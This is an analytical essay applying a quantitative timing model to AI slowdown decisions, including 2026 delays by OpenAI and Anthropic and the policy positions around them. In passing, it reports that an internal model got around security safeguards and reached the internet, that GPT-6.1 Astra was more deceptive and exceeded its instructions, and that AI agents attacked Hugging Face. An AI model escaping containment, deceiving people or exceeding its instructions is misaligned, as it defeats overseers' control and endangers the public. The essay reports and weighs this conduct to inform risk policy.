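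Suppose the decider needs another 12 months at full speed and is considering a delay that would add 12 more. Without the delay, λ is 15% a year, so a rival has a 13.9% chance of crossing first. The table shows how much the delay adds to that chance under three possible responses from rivals. For simplicity, each λ applies to the whole 24 months.

| Rival's response to the delay | λ during the delay | Chance that a rival crosses first | Added by the delay |
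|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 8% a year | 14.8% | 0.9 points |
| Does not change | 15% a year | 25.9% | 12.0 points |
| Speeds up | 25% a year | 39.3% | 25.4 points |

If the estimator gives these responses probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the delay adds an average of 10 percentage points to the chance that the less careful developer builds the technology first. If the excess risk is 10 percentage points, that increase adds about 1 percentage point of catastrophe risk. If a public, verifiable stop would raise the chance of a slowdown to 60% and lower the chance of no change to 30%, the delay would add 6.7 points to the less careful developer's chance of being first instead of 10.

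The probabilities should fit the delay under consideration. Rivals cannot respond to a secret delay, so the estimator should leave λ unchanged except to account for rivals having less to copy. Rivals could respond to a public unilateral pause in any of the three ways. If a company offers to pause only when its competitors do, the long delay happens only after they have agreed, and λ then covers developers outside the agreement and those who break it. The estimator should use the higher rate for the months spent waiting for an answer.

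The estimator also has to avoid counting the same response twice. If the catch-up time already assumes that the rival slows down once it has nothing to copy, the estimator should not adjust for that slowdown again. If the earlier calculation included a 70% chance that a capable rival chooses to cross, and the rival's response changes its willingness, the new probability should replace the 70%, not multiply it. The rival's risk needs its own pair of estimates, because a rival that speeds up may do so by taking less care.

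Nobody has good data on these responses, so it is often easier to work out how large a response would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, the decider's own risk is 10% and falling by 2 percentage points a year, the rival's risk is 20%, and the background hazard is 0.05% a year. Waiting is better as long as λ is below about 19.5% a year. If λ is 10% before any response, the delay would have to nearly double it to make waiting worse. If λ starts at 30%, waiting is better only if the delay leads rivals to cut that rate by at least 35%.

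## Comparing the rival's share with natural and other human-made hazards

During a delay, humanity remains exposed to asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as well as to the risk that a less careful rival builds the technology first. An estimator can compare these dangers by expressing each as a yearly chance of *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

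In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from each source over the next 100 years. Other figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts. They made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them.

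### From a century to a year

A chance p of catastrophe over T years corresponds to a constant yearly rate of

h = −ln(1 − p) / T.

Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, which gives a yearly rate of −ln(29/30)/100, or about 0.034%. For smaller risks, dividing the chance by the number of years gives almost the same answer. The tournament's long-range forecasts run from late 2022 to 2100, so T is 78 years.

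The last row of the table is an illustration, not a forecast. It multiplies an arrival rate of 30% a year by an excess risk of 10 percentage points.

| Hazard | Whose estimate | Chance over the period | Yearly rate | The rival's 3% as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Ord | 1 in 10,000 in 100 years | 0.0001% | 30,000 |
| All natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0043% by 2100 | 0.00006% | 54,000 |
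| Nuclear war | Ord | 1 in 1,000 in 100 years | 0.001% | 3,000 |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.0009% | 3,200 |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% | 420 |
| Climate change | Ord | 1 in 1,000 in 100 years | 0.001% | 3,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord | 1 in 30 in 100 years | 0.034% | 90 |
| Engineered pandemics | Superforecasters | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.0001% | 23,000 |
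| All pandemics | Biorisk experts | 1.01% by 2100 | 0.013% | 230 |
| A less careful rival | Illustration | 30% a year × 10 points | 3% | 1 |

The tournament counted only extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, while Ord also counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Hadshar warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable for this reason and because they end in different years. Less work went into the pandemic forecasts than into the others. The organisers worried that written arguments about deadly pathogens could be dangerous, so they asked about extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys. Williams reports that only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

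The table omits Ord's largest single figure, 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, because the timing model already counts that danger in the decider's own risk and the rival's. Adding it to the background hazard would count it twice.

Assuming a constant rate can also be misleading for a delay in the next few years. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.001% by 2030, or about 0.0001% a year, which is an eighth of their average rate up to 2100. But in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since his book because of the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. He thought existential risk from climate change had fallen, since the worst emissions path no longer looked plausible and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming.

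### Why arguments about timing turn on rivals

Each of these corrections is far too small to close the gap. By Ord's figures, the illustrative rival term is roughly 90 times the risk from engineered pandemics and 30,000 times all natural risk.

In the earlier example, the developer's own risk is 10% and falls by 2 percentage points a year. Each year of waiting adds about 0.03 points of risk from engineered pandemics, and less than 0.1 points from all of Ord's hazards other than AI combined, so neither could justify going ahead. The rival adds 3 points, which is enough to reverse the decision. So when a single company or country argues against delay on grounds of human survival, its argument nearly always depends on the risk from rivals, even if it also mentions pandemics and wars.

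Halving the rival's arrival rate would do far more to make a longer delay safer than eliminating engineered pandemics would. It would remove 1.5 percentage points of yearly risk, compared with about 0.03.

Leaving rivals out can also make very long delays look safe. McAleese's figure for yearly state risk is 0.003%, which by itself would allow a delay of a thousand years. That figure is about a tenth of Ord's for engineered pandemics and a thousandth of the illustrative rival term.

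However, the ratios describe only the early part of a delay. At an arrival rate of 30% a year, a rival is more likely than not to build the technology within two and a half years, and it can do so only once. If the excess risk stays at 10 points, the rival can add at most 10 points in total, so it would be a mistake to multiply 3% a year by 20 years and get 60%.

An estimator should also avoid combining optimists' estimates of the background hazard with pessimists' estimates of the rival's risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%, both assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Someone who accepts the 1% would need a special reason to think a particular rival is 10 percentage points more dangerous than the decider. If the excess risk is half a percentage point, the rival term falls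 to 0.15% a year. That is still about 160 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, so the risk from rivals can far exceed the other hazards even for people who think AI is fairly safe.

### Where rivals stop dominating

The rival term equals the background hazard when

λ = b / (q − r).

This is the *break-even arrival rate*. It leaves out a small correction in the extended formula, which multiplies b by the decider's chance of success. With the background hazard of 0.05% a year used in earlier examples and an excess risk of 10 percentage points, the break-even rate is 0.5% a year, or a 1-in-200 chance of a rival crossing in any given year.

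The result depends on what b includes. Besides the hazards in the table, Ord put the risk from unforeseen human-made hazards at 1 in 30, and the risk from a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios at 1 in 50. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found both surprisingly high compared with Ord's other figures. Including them raises Ord's non-AI total to about 0.09% a year. The superforecasters put total extinction risk at 1% by 2100. Subtracting 0.38 percentage points for AI leaves about 0.008% a year.

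| Background hazard | Yearly rate | Break-even λ if the excess risk is 10 points | Break-even λ if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except AI, superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Value in the earlier examples | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Everything except AI, Ord | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |

A verified worldwide halt could bring λ this low, but only if it worked much better than the agreement in the earlier example. In that example, secret breaches and open collapse together gave an arrival rate of about 2% a year, so the rival term would still be 0.2%, or four times the background hazard. To lower the arrival rate to 0.5%, the share of secret breaches that get no timely response would have to fall from 68% to about 20%, and the yearly chance of collapse from 6.5% to about 1.3%. As Bostrom observes, a ban that tight would be more likely to become permanent, because development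 could not continue anywhere.

Rivals might also be decades away. If the median time until a rival could cross is 30 years, with the same lognormal spread factor of 1.6, the yearly arrival rate stays below 0.5% for nearly ten years, and the decider could largely ignore rivals during that time. Leading AI companies were not in this position in 2026, when even the higher estimates of China's catch-up time were about a year.

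The rival term is also zero if rivals are as careful as the decider. At an arrival rate of 30% a year, it falls to 0.05% when the excess risk is about 0.17 percentage points. Nobody can measure two developers' risks that precisely, but the model uses only the average of the decider's beliefs about the excess risk. A decider who thinks a rival is equally likely to be 5 points safer or 5 points more dangerous should use an excess risk of zero.

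### What the decider wants to protect

The ranking of hazards also depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Forecasters in the tournament separately estimated the risk of disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing such a disaster by 2100, or about 0.05% a year, which is 55 times their rate for extinction from nuclear war. Nuclear experts gave it 8%, or 0.11% a year. A government that wants to prevent such disasters should therefore use a much larger b. It should also recalculate q and r, because a rival's system could kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone.

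If the aim is to prevent deaths among people now alive, the largest background hazard is ordinary mortality. Bostrom puts it at 2.5% a year, based on 40 remaining years of life, which is nearly as large as the illustrative rival term. With an excess risk of 10 points, counting this mortality raises the break-even arrival rate from 0.5% to 25% a year.

At an annual death rate of 2.5%, a developer with a 10% risk might go ahead even if it had no rivals, because another year of safety work would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, while deaths during that year would cause a loss equivalent to about 2.2 points.

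However, 2.5% is probably too high for a delay of a year or two, because it is an average over people's remaining lives, and most of their deaths will come when they are old. Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. In a world of a little over 8 billion people, that is a death rate of about 0.75% a year, which is the better figure for a short delay. At that rate, the illustrative rival term is four times as large as ordinary mortality, and the developer with a 10% risk and no rivals should keep working on safety.

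The answer also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so the rival in the illustration is roughly 40 times as dangerous to that person as everything else. For someone with a terminal illness, the rival is the smaller danger. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would give ordinary deaths much less weight, because humanity continues when individuals die, and would still see the rival as the main risk of waiting.

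### How far to trust the comparison

None of the human-made hazards has a well-measured rate. Ord wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and MichaelA thinks that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calculated from the tournament's forecasts that the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk from dangerous new biotechnology was 140 times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

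The forecasters' record so far doesn't settle which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

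The rival term is still the least well measured figure in the table. Nuclear forecasters have almost 80 years of experience with the weapons, but no rival has ever built the technology considered here. Depending on the assumptions about a rival, an arrival rate of 5% a year and an excess risk of 1 percentage point could give a term of 0.05%, while a rate of 100% and an excess of 20 points could give 20%, which is 400 times as large.

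This uncertainty affects the decision whether to wait more than it affects the ranking of hazards. If engineered pandemics were ten times as likely as Ord thinks, the illustrative rival term would still be about nine times the pandemic risk. A company with a close and clearly less careful rival can be fairly confident that the rival adds more risk to a delay than pandemics or nuclear war do. It can be much less confident that the rival adds more risk than another year of safety work would remove. At an arrival rate of 30%, the developer in the example should wait if the excess risk is below about 6.5 points and go ahead if it is above that. Even at that threshold, the rival term is more than 50 times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

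A rival term estimated with low confidence still belongs in the comparison, but multiplying the averages of its two parts gives the wrong average if the parts are correlated. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be slow and fairly careful, with an arrival rate of 10% a year and an excess risk of 5 points, or fast and careless, with 50% and 15 points. The two cases give rival terms of 0.5% and 7.5% a year, which average 4%. Multiplying the average arrival rate of 30% by the average excess risk of 10 points gives only 3%.

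## Testing the estimate on the AI slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading American AI companies postponed training runs, held back models and called for rules that would slow everyone down. They could not yet build superintelligent AI, so they were not deciding whether to build it, but we can still use the timing model to weigh each delay.

### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down first. It slowed the release of a coming model, Astra, paused some training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

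The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI launched it in early September as GPT-6 Astra and planned to release a stronger version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it cancelled that release, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. That month OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

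On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits on AI progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

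The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI publicly agreed the same day, and Microsoft's chief executive also supported the call. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier (Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it was worthwhile.

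On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety projects. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

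### Whether competitors slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at different times. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that neither company was stopping. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But OpenAI released three new models that month, which *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) called "breakneck speed". By December, OpenAI had replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

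Anthropic's November delay drew support in principle. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), their proposal includes no waiting period or means of enforcement.

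Neither the Chinese nor the US government took up the September call. Chinese developers kept advancing, and by December Moonshot had followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These events are only weak evidence about how rivals respond to a delay. Both American companies slowed after security failures across the industry, so they may have been reacting to those failures rather than to each other. An estimator could reasonably assign a higher probability to other American companies slowing down when one does. For Chinese developers, "does not change" is still the most likely response.

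It is also hard to tell whether a company gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. OpenAI was short of computing power when it discussed slowing down, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If a company would have waited anyway, its announcement postpones nothing and gives rivals little reason to think the danger is greater than they believed.

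### How much time the measures buy

The timing model requires an estimate of how long each measure postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland's December estimate for the six-week training delay is a median of only two to three days, because research on algorithms continues during the delay.

Lifland estimated the waiting periods separately for two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the best humans at AI research and can automate it completely. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate nearly all white-collar work and is closer to a crossing.

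| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone slips further because the waits accumulate, whereas the training delay happens only once.

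Lifland describes the figures as medians of wide distributions, and they rest on generous assumptions. The 14-day figures require Anthropic to continue its experiment throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The figures for the longer wait are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, and Congress is unlikely to pass a law that quickly, so a real law would probably gain less time than the table shows.

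### A delay of days by one company

Suppose a company's own risk would be 10% if it crossed without the delay, and safety work lowers this by 2 percentage points a year. As in an earlier example, other American companies have a combined arrival rate of 40% a year and foreign developers 10%. If every rival's risk is 20%, each year of waiting adds 5 percentage points of risk from rivals.

Over two and a half days, the company's safety gains lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.014 percentage points, while the risk from rivals rises by about 0.034 points. The net effect is a 0.02-point increase in risk, or about one chance in 5,000. The inputs aren't accurate enough for a difference this small to be meaningful.

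The result could also easily change sign. A 10-point gap between Anthropic and its nearest American competitors is hard to defend, since their grades for existential safety are almost the same. If American rivals are only 2 points more dangerous and foreign ones 10, waiting adds 1.8 points of risk a year instead of 5, and the benefit and the added risk nearly cancel. The sign is also uncertain for the 14-day wait. If it postpones a crossing by four weeks, the benefit is 0.15 points, and the added risk is 0.14 points at the lower yearly rate or 0.38 at the higher one.

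Anthropic's work during the delay probably matters more than the delay itself. Suppose the reassigned employees make own risk fall at a rate of 25% a year instead of 20% for six weeks. That would remove about 0.06 points of risk, roughly four times the gain from waiting two and a half extra days. Better protection of the model's weights would also lower λ by making theft less likely. If the thief's excess risk is 10 points, cutting a 5% yearly chance of theft by a tenth would remove 0.05 points of risk a year.

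Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days, because a company that releases a model late can lose six weeks of sales and prestige while the date when anyone reaches superintelligence hardly changes.

A company that stops altogether has to consider a much larger risk from rivals. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a competitor does. In the timing model, those figures mean an own risk of 20% and an excess risk of 20 points. If safety work removes a fifth of the company's risk each year, or 4 points, stopping is a bad bet only when λ is above about 20% a year. A company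 with close competitors may well face a higher rate. The argument against stopping alone does not carry over to a national rule, because a country that can bind all of its companies may not face a rate that high.

### A year's slowdown by one country

A one-year national slowdown would use up most or all of the American lead. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the AI Futures Project estimates the catch-up time at about a year.

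The table applies the earlier method to delays of different lengths. The United States' own risk again starts at 10%, and safety work lowers it at a rate of 20% a year, while China's risk stays at 20%. China's chance of crossing first is the product of the probabilities of four steps, the last two of which are 70% and 80%. The probability of the second step, covering the remaining distance, is 10%, 30% and 50% in the first three rows and 25% and 50% in the last two. These numbers are illustrative, as before. The table leaves out the background hazard, which adds less than 0.1 points.

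| Length of delay | Median catch-up time | Chance that China crosses first because of the delay | Safety gained | Risk added by China | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.4% | 1.0 points | Under 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8.4% | 1.8 points | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 18 months | 12 months | 23% | 2.6 points | 2.9 points | −0.3 points |
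| 6 months | 7 months | 5.2% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 12 months | 7 months | 24% | 1.8 points | 2.9 points | −1.1 points |

A year's slowdown is worthwhile if the catch-up time is 12 months and harmful if it is seven, the figure implied by Parrack's estimate of research speeds. More generally, a slowdown is worthwhile if the chance that it causes China to build dangerous AI first is below about 15%. The available evidence isn't enough to tell whether the chance is that low. If Parrack is right that the United States could use its computing power to rebuild a lost lead, China would be less likely to build it first, and a longer delay would be safer.

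A six-month delay lowers the risk under either catch-up time. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to cause a slightly shorter delay than that, so the case for a rule requiring that wait depends much less on knowing exactly how far behind China is.

### What each policy position assumes

People who disagree about slowing down AI often disagree about the inputs to this calculation. The table gives inputs to the timing model that would justify each position. They are inferred from each side's recommendations, since none of the four sides states its case in these terms.

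| Position | How fast safety work lowers risk | Arrival rate of rivals | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: slow down together in democracies, control chips, no general pause | By half in a year or two | High if America stops, manageable if it slows down and chip controls work | Large for authoritarian states |
| AI Futures Project: pause now, then seek a deal with China | Too slowly for the American lead to be enough | Under about 3% a year with a deal | Large enough to justify a slow race if the deal fails |
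| Treaty-based halt | Unknown, possibly decades | Near zero, but only with a worldwide ban | Near zero, because any developer would probably fail |
| Opponents of legislation | Slowly, or fast enough without new laws | Above about 20% a year from China | Large |

### Slowing down among democracies

Amodei's strongest argument is that extra time is more useful now than it used to be. He writes that when people first proposed a pause in 2023, AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If that means at least halving it, own risk has to fall by at least 50% over one year or 29% a year over two, compared with about 18% a year in the examples above.

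Amodei wants the limits to apply to every leading company in democratic countries, so that none loses its place by being careful. For a company like Anthropic, this would remove most of λ. He opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In the model, this means their excess risk is large. He would slow them by restricting their access to chips. In testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on the subject that Amodei supports.

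But Amodei's own figures suggest that America's lead is too short for the delay he wants. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. The same share of a six- to 12-month lead is six weeks to three months. The 60- to 90-day wait could use all of that, and an extra year or two would use the whole lead. His plan therefore needs chip controls to lengthen the lead considerably or China to slow down too. Lifland also doubts that a year or two is enough, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

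Other critics dispute the excess risk. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, q is lower and the United States can wait longer. Mowshowitz instead doubts r, because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. If he is right, having Anthropic go first protects people less than Amodei believes.

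Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A rule that holds everyone back would help preserve its position. That is a good reason to have outsiders check Anthropic's estimates of q and r, but it does not make a slowdown more dangerous.

### A pause followed by a deal

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland's main reason is that nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

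The opening pause looks fairly safe in the national example. Six months of talks add between 0.4% and 5% to the chance that China crosses first, provided the United States resumes if the talks fail. Resuming on time could be difficult, because China would have a reason to prolong the negotiations and benchmarks might not show in time that it was catching up.

The case for the long slowdown depends much more on the agreement. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the developer's own risk starts at 20% and falls at the usual rate, ten years of safety work lowers it to 2.7%. With a rival whose risk stays at 20%, waiting that long is best only if λ is no higher than about 3% a year. In the earlier example of an agreement, λ was 2%, so a fairly successful agreement could justify the delay, but one that collapsed early could not.

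China might also refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. This makes a voluntary American pause without a credible threat a weaker opening move than Lifland hopes. Plan A addresses the same problem by offering China time to catch up, but Washington may refuse to make that offer.

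In August, the AI Futures Project itself suggested that domestic regulation might sensibly come before an international agreement. A mandatory wait for American companies would be one way to start, and it would delay dangerous capabilities without first requiring China's agreement.

### A worldwide halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an international agreement to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and people could keep using today's safe applications. The plan relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust one another.

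The best argument for requiring a worldwide halt is that careful developers may not be much safer than careless ones. If superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly end in catastrophe, whoever built it, then the excess risk is close to zero and there is no reason to hurry. But a country that stops alone hardly reduces the danger. If λ is 30% a year, there is a 95% chance that someone else builds the technology within ten years. At 2% a year, the chance is 18%. On these assumptions, winning the slow race that the AI Futures Project keeps as a last resort would be almost as bad as losing it, so the race would achieve very little.

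Someone who thinks a careful developer's risk is 10% and a careless one's is 20% has much less reason to insist on a worldwide halt, since a national slowdown can help. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible, and the evidence on agreements partly supports him. In Gan's main example, two countries could sustain a pause for less than 19 months, while a halt until the technology is safe might have to last far longer. Supporters of a halt can reply that if their estimate of r is right, even an agreement that eventually fails is better than none, because it prevents a catastrophe for as long as it lasts.

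### Leaving it to the companies

Opponents of legislation make two main arguments, one about China and one about the companies. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that slowing American laboratories would hand China the lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also warned about China when he opposed a moratorium in September, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026).

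If the risks are the same as those used for the national slowdown, waiting would be harmful at a Chinese arrival rate above about 20% a year. If Chinese laboratories need seven months to catch up, the rate could get that high after the first several months of a halt. This argument against waiting is much weaker when a rule delays dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Chinese laboratories would also have less to copy if American ones held back.

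When Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off policy on AI, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as exposing a bluff. Sacks has a point, because a handful of companies could slow the frontier without a new law if all of them wanted to.

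Amodei answers that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Saunders notes that Congress already had a bill to relax antitrust law for this purpose, but the House was preparing to vote on a different bill, about data centres' power costs. Even with such a law, voluntary restraint would fail if even one company refused, and the chance of that was 41% a year in the earlier example of five developers. Jackson adds that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its dangerous product reaches the public, even though OpenAI made a good decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

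The argument about China also counts against Sacks's alternative. If a one-year slowdown would let China win, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson, who warned about China, also said that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Someone who holds both views has to believe that companies can make AI safe without slowing down much.

OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work in 2026 without a law, which partly supports Sacks. But Lifland estimates that Anthropic's voluntary measures would postpone the automation of most white-collar work by about a month at most, while a mandatory 60- to 90-day wait would postpone it by three and a half to five months.
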